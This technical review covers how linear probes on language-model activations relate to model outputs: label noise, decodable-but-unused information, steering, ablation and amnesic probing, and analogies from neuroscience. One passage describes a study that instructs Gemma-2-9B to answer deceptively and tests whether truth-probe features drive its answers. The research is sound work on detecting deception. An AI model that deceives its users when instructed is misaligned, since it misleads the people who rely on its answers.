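Label errors distort a probe's score most when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are harmful and annotators mislabel 1% of all inputs at random. The test set then has 99 harmful inputs with the right label and 999 harmless ones labelled as harmful. A perfect probe would appear to miss 91% of the harmful inputs.

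Errors in the training labels matter less if they are random and data are plentiful. In a balanced dataset, random errors shorten the estimated signal and add noise along its direction, but they don't change the direction of the best weights. With little data, a probe can memorise the mistakes. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, in a simple model, a linear classifier can fit even the wrong labels perfectly when the data have somewhat fewer dimensions than there are examples.

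Systematic labeling errors are harder to detect than random ones. If annotators tend to label rude but honest answers as deceptive, a probe can learn to detect rudeness and still score well on test labels from the same annotators. The score then overstates how well the probe detects deception.

Some inputs may have no single correct label for a concept. Suppose annotators all agree on whether a comment is hateful for 80% of comments, and split 70 to 30 on each of the rest. If each comment's label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, no decoder can be right more than 94% of the time on average, even with perfect knowledge of the text. A narrower definition might raise this ceiling, but the probe would then measure a different concept.

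Researchers can estimate the effect of random errors by having two annotators label the same inputs independently. If each is wrong 5% of the time on a concept with two values, they agree on 90.5% of inputs. A perfect probe would match either annotator's labels 95% of the time, so a probe can agree with an annotator more often than a second annotator does. If the annotators share a misconception, their agreement rises and the estimated error rate falls, although the labels are no more accurate.

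## Information that is decodable but missing from the output

A probe can score far above any reasonable floor and still disagree with the model's output. In many tasks, researchers have trained probes that recover the correct answer from a model's activations on inputs where the model answers wrongly. Such a probe does not show whether the error arose when the model converted its final activations into scores for the possible answers or when it then picked the answer with the highest score.

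### From activations to an answer

Suppose a prompt pairs several nouns with tasks, such as "baker: carry", and then asks for the task of one noun. Let Z be the correct task, and let R be the activation vector at the last token, immediately before the model's output map. The output map is a matrix that converts R into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Let S be the scores of the candidate tasks and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score, which is the model's answer. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so the data-processing inequality gives

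H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ),

where H(Z|X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal decoder that sees X.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use this chain to separate two losses of information about Z. The first, H(Z|S) − H(Z|R), is the information that R contains but the candidate scores S do not. The second, H(Z|Ẑ) − H(Z|S), is the information lost when the model keeps only the name of the top candidate. Comparing a probe on R with the model's answer skips S, so it cannot separate the two losses.

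In the counterexample, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R equals Z, and the two class scores are S = (0, Z − 2). The score for class one is −2 or −1, always below the 0 for class zero, so the model always picks class zero and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R would be right every time, but so would a decoder of the scores, because the score for class one determines Z. H(Z|R) and H(Z|S) are both 0 bits, while H(Z|Ẑ) is 1 bit because the model's answer Ẑ never changes. Adding 1.5 to the score for class one would correct every error. A gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy therefore does not show that the model lost information before the output.

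Testing a probe only on the model's errors also biases the comparison in the probe's favor. Suppose the model and the probe are each right on 70% of inputs, and their errors are independent. The probe is then right on 70% of the model's errors, where the model's accuracy is zero by definition, but the model is also right on 70% of the probe's errors. In a yes-or-no task, a probe trained only on the model's errors could reach 100% accuracy on them by learning to reverse the model's answer.

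### Correct probes on wrong answers

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to each of two keys and then ask for the first key's word. Each assignment was followed by 256 filler tokens. The model answered 20% of the prompts correctly. On trials where it named a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 candidates. A probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8.3% of the time, so the word became readable at the last token late in the network.

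The result depends on how hard the task is. With 512 filler tokens, the final-layer probe reached 0.390, but it reached 0.124 when the prompts gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first. On this harder task, it reached 0.354 with 256 filler tokens.

Karim and colleagues call I(Z; R) the available information and I(Z; Ẑ) the used information, and they treat a gap between them as proof that the model fails to use information it has. In the counterexample, these definitions would give one bit available and none used, although the scores contain all the information. Karim and colleagues also restated the correct assignments every 128 tokens, which raised the model's accuracy with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 of 400 to 399 of 400. This remedy changes the input, so its success reveals little about what the original activations contained.

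In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 models on prompts with eight noun–task pairs, 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, a probe's accuracy when the model answered incorrectly averaged 0.32, compared with 0.125 for guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. When they kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn, the probe's output followed the question more often than chance in 15 of the 16 models.

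This makes it unlikely that the probe does the lookup itself. If the activations were just the sum of one part that depends on the list and another that depends on the question, changing the question would shift a linear probe's scores by the same amounts whatever the list contained. Because the pairs are random, such a probe could hardly pick out the answer to each question.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found a similar gap for syntax in *Encoded but Not Decoded*. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. They tested models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. They recorded the model's choice between the two nouns, the choice obtained by applying the output map to each layer's activations, and the accuracy of linear probes. Qwen3-14B chose correctly 79.2% of the time, averaged over two question formats. The output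 map also reached 79.2% at its best layer, while the best probe reached 100%. The errors were concentrated in sentences like the one with "promised", where the nearest noun is the wrong answer. In one format, the model got 58.3% of these right, compared with 95.8% of the others.

The probe had two advantages. It read activations at the two nouns and the verb "leave" instead of the token where the model answers, and the reported score is the best over all 40 layers and five combinations of these positions, or 200 probes. If these probes guessed at random and independently, the best would still reach about 70% on 48 sentences. Selection cannot explain Qwen3-14B's perfect score, though it could explain the 0.604 that Lu and colleagues report for Gemma-4 E4B. A probe can therefore read who leaves from somewhere in Qwen3-14B's activations, but the comparison does not establish that R contains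 more than S.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 yes-or-no questions about worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions that agree with common sense, then froze it. The probe's accuracy on the 80 questions was at least 96.9% in every model, while the accuracy of the models' own answers ranged from 35.0% to 52.5%.

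Each question had a counterfactual partner that swapped cause and effect, so the probe had to give opposite answers to nearly identical wording. As controls, Ding and Zhang repeated the procedure with made-up words and with random directions, and trained probes on shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy by 0.30 to 0.36. They acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged only 0.672.

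Accuracy also depended on the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B answered 26.3% of the questions correctly with an ordinary yes or no, but 98.8% when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The arrows may also pose an easier question, since an arrow from smoking to cancer is correct whether smoking causes cancer or prevents it.

Ding and Zhang tested whether the activations could produce a correct answer. They took 42 questions that this model had got wrong and replaced its late-layer activations at the last token with those from a matched commonsense question, which corrected 24 of the errors. This is weak evidence, because there were only two possible answers and imposing another question's answer would be right about half the time. Changing only the component along the probe's direction had almost no effect.

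### How much the scores retain

The output map usually converts a few thousand activations into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so it need not lose any information. A decoder with all the scores could recover R exactly, unless changing R along some direction leaves every score unchanged. Information can still be lost when a researcher looks at only a few candidate tokens, or when the model's final choice depends on only a few.

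In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that process images and text. They showed the models pictures of coloured shapes and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a gray rubber cube in the image?" They then trained linear probes on the activations and on increasingly large sets of scores. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

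| What the probe reads | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Scores for all variants of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| 30–40 highest scores | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many scores | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many scores | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Activations at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |

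The scores for "yes" and "no" contain almost nothing about colour, while the scores of a few dozen words contain about as much as a linear probe can get from the activations. Recovering the number of other objects, which has little to do with the question, takes many more scores. Whether a property "reached the output" therefore depends on which scores count as the output. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted other agents' decisions far better than scores did, but it used only the score for accepting an offer, so its result does not conflict with the findings above.

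The properties in the image study were incidental to the answer. Two results concern actual errors:

- Ravulapalli and colleagues flagged likely errors by checking whether the probe and the model disagreed. This raised AUC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's output probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, was only 0.025, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078.
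- Ravulapalli and Chadha probed six models that had to track a variable through a Python program. The probes often recovered the correct value on errors, but in none of the six models did they beat the model's scores.

### Comparing state and scores during training

A direct test is to train one decoder on R and another on S, then compare them on the same new errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this at two public checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, one from early in training and one from late. Their prompts contained six noun–task pairs, with 25 possible tasks, and were worded differently for training, validation and testing. The last column is positive if the decoder of the activations has the lower log loss.

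| Training step | Model errors | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from scores | Log-loss advantage of activations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 0.047 | 0.026 | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 0.140 | 0.181 | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) |

At the late checkpoint, the activations had no detectable advantage over the scores, but the test was weak. Neither decoder clearly beat the 0.167 accuracy expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. The activation decoder had 2,048 inputs but only 500 training examples, 20 per task. The score decoder had only 25 inputs, so scarce data hurt it less. R may still contain information that S lacks, but this experiment gives no reason to believe it does.

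Probes at other layers did much better. On a separate set of 400 prompts at the late checkpoint, a probe at a selected layer identified the correct task in 225 of the 272 cases the model got wrong. At step 1,000, the figure was only 75 of 330. Probes on the final layer reached about 0.38 over all late-checkpoint trials, roughly 0.32 below the best layer. The correct task may become harder to read linearly in the last layers, or some of the information may disappear there.

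Training also brought the correct answer closer to being chosen. In the experiment with the two decoders, the correct task had the second-highest score on 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and on 43 of 193 at step 143,000. The median gap between the chosen task's score and the correct one's fell from 2.9 to 1.6, which means the chosen task went from about 19 times as likely as the correct one to about 5 times as likely.

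### Steering toward the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether they could correct the errors by changing the activations. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector pointing from the model's answer toward the probe's, half as long as the activation vector. They then ran the remaining layers. Once the probe is trained, this method needs no correct labels. For comparison, they steered toward the correct answer and, separately, along a random vector of the same length. The table shows how many errors each method repaired in Pythia-1.4B.

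| Training step | Errors | Toward the correct answer | Toward the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At the last checkpoint, steering toward the probe's answer repaired 64% of the errors, compared with 8% for a random direction, and raised accuracy over all trials from 0.323 to 0.753. At step 8,000, steering slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.255 to 0.238, because it made more correct answers wrong than it repaired errors. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, steering repaired 100 of 182 errors at the last checkpoint, compared with 15 for a random direction.

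When the probe's answer is correct, steering toward it is the same intervention as steering toward the correct answer, so the 183 additional repairs at step 8,000 must all come from errors on which the probe was wrong. Later layers can therefore respond to a vector for the correct answer even when the probe cannot find that answer in the original activations. The 174 late repairs show that a probe can extract an answer and return it in a form that later layers turn into output, but not that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

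Steering fails in other settings. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a clinical task in which linear probes separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Steering with SAE features changed no answers. The best method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of 65 correct detections into errors. Such a failure may only mean that the researchers chose an ineffective layer. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' earlier experiments, even steering toward the correct answer corrected only 18% of errors in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

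### Four explanations

**A poor choice rule.** The scores may be enough to identify the right answer even when choosing the highest one gives a wrong answer, as in the counterexample. The clinical study could be such a case. Its model caught 65 of 144 hazards (45%), and the reported 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour appears to be the probe's AUC minus this catch rate. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a model whose scores ranked every hazard above every harmless case could still catch only 45% of hazards if its threshold were too high.

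**Directions that later layers do not use.** Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, identified separate subspaces of the residual stream for the correct answer and for the model's prediction. Aligning the two reduced the knowledge-prediction gap. In the noun–task experiments, however, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the output was at least as sensitive to the direction for the correct pair on errors as on other trials. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests the output map by keeping the final activations fixed and applying the map from a different training checkpoint. If that map produces the correct answer, the error came from the original map.

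**Competing answers.** A model's activations may support the correct answer but support another answer more. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested eight models on factual questions. It counted the correct answer as readable if, at a middle layer, the output map ranked its first token above those of up to eight answers to similar questions. The correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures. The researchers then edited the final activations, using the correct answer as a guide. Raising its support to the median level in the model's successes made its first token rank first in 83% to 92% of failures. Setting the main competing answer to its typical level in successes did so in only 3% to 8%, and random changes did so in under 1%. The correct answer therefore usually had too little support to rank first, even when the main competing answer had no more support than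 usual.

Models were no closer to producing readable answers than unreadable ones. When Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures by the initial gap in scores, the same edit repaired the readable ones less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Even when the first token became correct, most full answers were still wrong.

Competition can depend on the prompt's format. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) asked models to count repeated words. In Llama-3.2, a linear probe could read the correct count at the layer where the wrong answer formed. Some models gave the right count when the words were separated by commas instead of spaces. The study attributes the errors to a built-in bias, which repeated words trigger and commas suppress.

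A probe may compute the answer itself from activations that contain only ingredients or parts of it. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, asked models to choose three of eight pictured items within several constraints. Linear probes predicted whether an item belonged to the solution with an AUC of 0.685 to 0.729, while the models gave valid answers on 6% to 13% of the problems. This gap could arise because the probes were scored on single items and the models on whole answers. A decoder that was right about each item 70% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right only 6% of the time.

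*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that during written reasoning, a probe for the final answer may track the candidate answer the model is about to name rather than the model's conclusion.

Each pair of explanations predicts a different result in at least one test.

| Explanations | Test | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice rule or unread directions | Compare decoders of the final activations and of the candidate scores on new errors | Equally good decoders favour a poor choice rule. A reliable advantage for the activations favours unread directions. |
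| Poor choice rule or competing answers | Add a fixed correction to each candidate's score, fitted on other inputs | Widespread repairs favour a poor choice rule. A rival that changes from input to input would survive the correction. |
| Poor choice rule or a probe's own computation | Train a simple decoder on the candidate scores alone | Success favours a poor choice rule. If only a flexible probe on the activations succeeds, it may be computing the answer. |
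| Unread directions or competing answers | Remove the rival from the prompt | If the correct answer now wins, competition caused the error. If its score stays no higher than those of other wrong candidates, later layers may not read it. |
| Unread directions or a probe's own computation | Test a linear probe on new combinations of facts and questions | Success suggests that the network has combined them. Failure suggests that the probe learned a shortcut. |
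| Competing answers or a probe's own computation | Compare the correct answer's score with those of the other losing candidates | A clearly higher score favours competition. No difference favours a computation by the probe. |

A null result is informative only if the decoders are good enough, and they were not in the comparison at Pythia's late checkpoint. Different errors in one model may also have different causes. The selected-layer probe identified the correct task in 225 cases where the model erred. In 78 of these, the model gave the correct task a probability of at least 1/6, which is an even share among the six tasks. Close competition between tasks plausibly explains many of these errors. In the other 147, the correct task got less than an even share, though a decoder might still recover it from the pattern of all the scores.

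## Testing whether the network uses what a probe decodes

A probe's predictions can match a model's output even if the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes, because both may depend on the same property of the input through separate computations. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they try to identify which neurons an animal relies on for a decision. They correlate neurons' activity with the animal's choices, or they switch neurons off and see whether its behaviour changes, and the two methods sometimes give different results.

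### Choice correlations

When an animal sees the same stimulus many times, both its neurons' responses and its judgements vary. The choice correlation of neuron k, Cₖ, is the correlation between the neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus across these repeats. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, give its value for a brain that estimates the stimulus by a weighted sum of activity with weights w:

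Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / (σₖ √(wᵀΣw)),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the neuron's noise. Σw is also the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues use to interpret a probe's weights. A neuron's choice correlation therefore depends on the noise it shares with every other neuron in the readout, as well as on its own weight.

The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, where f′ lists how fast each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus. The covariance then cancels:

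Cₖ = (f′ₖ/σₖ) / √(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′).

The numerator is the neuron's sensitivity to the stimulus. The denominator is the sensitivity of the whole population, which equals the animal's if the animal reads the population optimally. A neuron that is a fifth as sensitive as the animal should therefore have a choice correlation of 0.2. Experimenters can check this prediction without measuring Σ or recording every neuron.

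Choice correlations are easy to misread because a unit can have a choice correlation of zero when the readout uses it and a high one when the readout doesn't. For the earlier pair of units with Δμ = (1, 0) and a noise correlation of 0.8, the best readout subtracts 0.8 times the second unit from the first, which gives choice correlations of 0.6 for the first unit and 0 for the second. If the readout used only the first unit, they would be 1 and 0.8.

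Experiments on macaques judging the direction in which they are moving give a real example of this. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predict the animals' choices much better than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), yet inactivating MSTd impairs performance and inactivating VIP does not. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that two opposite explanations fit both kinds of data. The brain may give VIP too much weight or too little, and which explanation is right depends on the structure of the shared noise. Inactivation is also hard to interpret by itself, because the brain may respond by changing the weights it gives other areas.

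Choice correlations are also relevant to whether information saturates as neurons are added. If 10,000 neurons each have a d′ of 0.1 and independent noise, the population has a d′ of 10, and an optimal readout would give each neuron a choice correlation of 0.01. Measured choice correlations are much larger. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues explain that either shared noise limits the information in the population, or the information grows with the number of neurons and the brain extracts only a tiny fraction of it.

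### Stimulus information that informs the choice

*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a neural code should include only features of activity that carry information about the stimulus and that the animal uses to make its choice. For example, the exact timing of spikes may carry information about a stimulus, but a downstream circuit that responds only to the number of spikes can't use that information.

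A feature can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice without contributing to performance. Suppose a group of neurons reflects both the colour of a light and an animal's habit of turning left or right, and the animal follows its habit. An experimenter could decode the colour and the choice from these neurons, even though the colour has no effect on the choice.

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, turned the idea into a measure called intersection information. It uses the joint probabilities of the stimulus S, the neural response R and the choice C on the same trial. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* gives the definition as the smaller of two quantities: the information about C that S and R share, and the information about S that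 C and R share. The information about C that S and R share is the largest value of

I(S; R) − I(S; R | C)

over all joint distributions that preserve the observed relation between S and C and between R and C. Exchanging S and C in this definition gives the other quantity. In the example with the habit, both are zero because the colour and the choice are independent.

A researcher could apply intersection information to a network by letting S be the concept, R the probe's score and C the model's answer. A high value would not show that the network uses what the probe decodes. Suppose one group of units determines the answer and another only copies it. If the answer always matches the concept, both groups have the maximum intersection information, even though switching off the second group would not change the answer. Panzeri and colleagues therefore use such statistics to form hypotheses and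 propose testing them by altering the activity.

### Less information with better behaviour

Measures of information can also mislead if the downstream readout requires information in a particular form. In the posterior parietal cortex of mice performing perceptual tasks, noise correlations reduced the information about the stimulus. In a sound task, a linear decoder using activity at two moments was right about 60% of the time, and removing the correlations by shuffling raised its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Yet the correlations were stronger when the mice chose correctly, whereas they should have been weaker if more information always meant better choices.

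In their review of neuromorphic circuits, Panzeri and colleagues explain this result by how neurons combine their inputs. A neuron sums its inputs over a short time and responds nonlinearly, so it is more likely to fire if its input spikes arrive together. Suppose two input neurons each fire with probability 0.3 when a stimulus is present and 0.05 when it is absent, and that the stimulus is present half the time. If the two fire independently, the best decoder reports the stimulus whenever either fires, and it is right 71% of the time. A downstream neuron that responds only when both fire is right 54% of the time. If the two inputs instead always fire together, at the same individual rates, the best decoder's accuracy falls to 62.5% and the downstream neuron's rises to 62.5%.

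The mouse data fit this account. In models fitted to the animals' choices, the decoded stimulus had a larger effect on trials where different neurons or moments gave consistent signals. The models predicted that the mice would perform worse without the correlations, even though the neurons would then hold more information, but nobody tested this by removing the correlations in a living brain. More direct evidence comes from mice trained to report artificial activation of neurons in the olfactory bulb. More synchronous activation had a larger effect on their choices.

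Not all recordings show this result. The journal's reviewers of the paper by Ni and colleagues call the opposite pattern, in which weaker correlations accompany better performance, highly robust. Whether correlation helps depends on how the signal is read out. It can help when the (artificial) network's own units read the signal. For example, if each input is 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is positive only when both inputs are 1. Training could therefore make a signal more useful to the next layer while lowering the accuracy of the best probe.

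### When the next weights ignore a direction

Suppose a layer has two units, and the next layer computes only y = x₁. If x₂ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, a probe can decode truth perfectly from x₂. But the weight on x₂ is zero, so changing x₂ has no effect on y. The same holds in a larger layer for any direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero. Such a direction is unlikely in a transformer's residual stream, because many later components read from the stream and all of them would have to map the direction to zero.

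A direction usually has some effect on the network's output, so a test should measure the size of that effect. Let the activation vector be a sum of features, h = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ. If the output is v·h and the probe's score is w·h, removing feature i changes the output by −fᵢ(v·dᵢ) and the probe's score by −fᵢ(w·dᵢ). A feature can therefore have a large effect on the probe's score and almost none on the output. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, so v is the gradient of the output with respect to h and describes only the effect of small changes.

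### Removing what a probe finds

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations, a method they called amnesic probing. The method trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions the probe uses from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until none can decode the property. The model then continues from the altered activations, and any change in its predictions indicates how much it relied on the property. The experiments showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance for the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

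Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma argued in 2022 that using a probe to remove a concept from a model's activations can fail. Even if the concept's features are enough for perfect accuracy, a trained probe is likely to also use other features, so removing the probe's direction removes a mix of the concept and those other features.

A related failure occurs with the pair of units that has Δμ = (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8. The best probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). After a researcher projects out this direction, a new probe can still read the concept with 59% accuracy. Projecting out the new probe's direction as well erases both units, including the second, which never carried any signal. If the model needed the second unit for something else, its performance would fall, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had used the concept. Projecting out Δμ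 instead removes the concept in one step and leaves the second unit intact.

An intervention that removes a concept should remove it completely and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers can check for complete removal by testing new probes on the altered activations, but this covers only the kinds of probes they try. To check that the intervention is selective, they can test whether other properties are still decodable and whether the network still performs other tasks.

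### Truth features in Gemma-2-9B

Tiwari and colleagues compared the features that a truth probe weights most with those that affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively, and recorded the layer-20 activations at the last prompt token. Their probe, a single direction fitted by a published regression method, separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

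They then used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment of a feature's direction with the probe. The output ranking used the sensitivity of the model's preference for "True" over "False" to the feature's strength, measured by the average size of the gradient. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features, and the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

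To test the features' effects, the researchers subtracted each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activations and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the changed answers were not nonsense.

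The 27% is the most favourable of these figures. On a held-out half of the statements, with 28 features per group, the rates were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The effect of shared features peaked at 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with 126 because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

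| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the output ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The procedure that selected the set in the top row considers how strongly each feature fires as well as its alignment with the probe. Removing that set changed the most answers, even though the procedure doesn't use the output's gradient. Both simple rankings ignore fᵢ, but removing a feature that never fires has no effect, however well its direction aligns with w or v. The study is therefore evidence against inferring causes from a probe's weights, but it does not show that probes are useless for finding causes. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the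 direction does affect behaviour in this model. Ghosh's truth-probe experiments, by contrast, left answers largely unchanged.

It is less clear that the removed features represent truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Most of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the rates also differed, with 12% of the "True" answers changing and 4% of the "False" ones. A general shift towards "False" could produce this pattern. SAE strengths are never negative, so setting a feature to zero removes its average contribution as well as its variation between statements, and losing the average can shift every answer in the same direction. Setting each feature to its average strength instead would test whether the variation matters. Tiwari and colleagues also caution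 that their results come mainly from one model, layer and SAE.

### Steering where decoders fail

In the reverse case, a vector changes the output although no decoder can find the answer in the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To build one for antonyms, he averaged the activations at the last token of prompts containing worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. He then added a multiple of the difference to the activations on new prompts. The experiments covered 72 combinations of 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

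For comparison, Nadaf applied each model's output map to the unsteered activations at every layer and counted an answer as readable if its token was among the ten highest-scoring. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both tests, steering and decoding both succeeded in 58 combinations. Steering alone succeeded in 10 and decoding alone in only 3, though Nadaf had expected decoding alone to be the more common of the two.

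Rescaling and shifting the activations before applying the output map made little difference, but a small neural network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations. For identifying the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 8% with the output map, 91% with the neural network, and 100% with steering. Every decoder failed in the other 5 combinations, where steering accuracy was between 46% and 90%.

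These five cases are weaker evidence than they seem:

- Three of them involve the colours of objects. The neural network's top ten included the right colour more than 80% of the time, but it did at least as well on a control task with shuffled labels. There are so few colours that a list of ten contains most of them whatever the input. The test therefore could not detect information about colour even if it was there.
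- One involves first letters in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering counted as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in up to three generated tokens, so repeating the original word would pass.
- One involves synonyms, for which the neural network had about 70 words to learn from and was tested on new ones.

Steering and decoding were also scored differently. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88%, yet the output map found the answer in at most 7.8% of cases, even after steering. At the last layer, the output map gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so a model about to name the capital should score highly on this test. The steering test accepted the capital anywhere in five generated tokens, so the model may often have produced something else first, or a different token for the same name.

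Steering can in principle work where decoding fails. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ and x₂ is zero on every normal input. No probe can learn anything from x₂, but adding to it changes y. A function vector may also start a computation whose answer does not exist until later layers. This would fit Nadaf's finding that the vectors usually worked best in early layers, while the output map could read answers only in late ones. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector for object colours raised the share of readable answers from 1% to 92%, so steering can create the information that decoders had failed to find.

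### How interventions mislead

**Redundant copies.** An ablation can leave the answer unchanged because another part of the network carries the same information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both equal +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model answers "true" if x₁ + x₂ is positive. Removing either unit changes no answers, though the model uses both. It does halve the sum, so a researcher who also measures the output score would notice the effect. Removing both units would reveal the full effect.

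Copies can also be spread across layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction that separates text from images while models solved problems stated only in words. In Emu3, removing it in early layers reduced accuracy on the same tasks about as much as removing it in late layers, which suggests that the model holds redundant copies of spatial information.

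**General damage.** If an ablation lowers performance, the model may have needed the removed activity for something other than the concept. Panzeri and colleagues call a neural population permissive if it affects performance without supplying information about the stimulus, for example by controlling attention. Comparing tasks helps identify such effects. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction found by Zhang and colleagues lowered accuracy at following navigation instructions on a grid by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points.

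A direction might still seem special just because it accounts for a large part of the activations, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with random directions whose removal took away the same amount of activity. Removing the real direction lowered spatial accuracy by 15.2 points more than logical accuracy, whereas removing the random ones lowered it by 1.9 points less than logical accuracy on average.

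Their results for BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which both interpret and generate images, are ambiguous. Probes could read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing the corresponding directions damaged performance on other tasks as well as spatial ones. Removing a direction from the pathway for generating images had a selective effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the readable information in the interpretation pathway does not drive spatial reasoning. However, the broad damage could also hide a specific contribution from that pathway.

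Activation patching replaces a network's activations on one input with those from another to test whether the output changes accordingly. The output can also change because the patch disrupts the original activations, even if it transfers no relevant information. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested the small model Pythia-160M on unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone whose name is missing. The right name is "Mary", but early in training the model prefers "John", scoring "Mary" 0.753 lower on average. Replacing the activations at the second "John" with those from a sentence that has "Alice" there put "Mary" ahead by 0.200. Random vectors of the same length put "Mary" nearly as far ahead, by 0.167, so the improvement came from disrupting the original activations, not from information about Alice.

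Patching an attention head can also introduce a competitor, because an output taken from a sentence about other people may raise the score of one of their names. To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over many sentences without a repeated name. The score difference still improved, by 0.804, so the heads' normal output had been contributing to the error. To test what the heads do, they then changed which name the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, and the heads' contribution moved to the substituted name.

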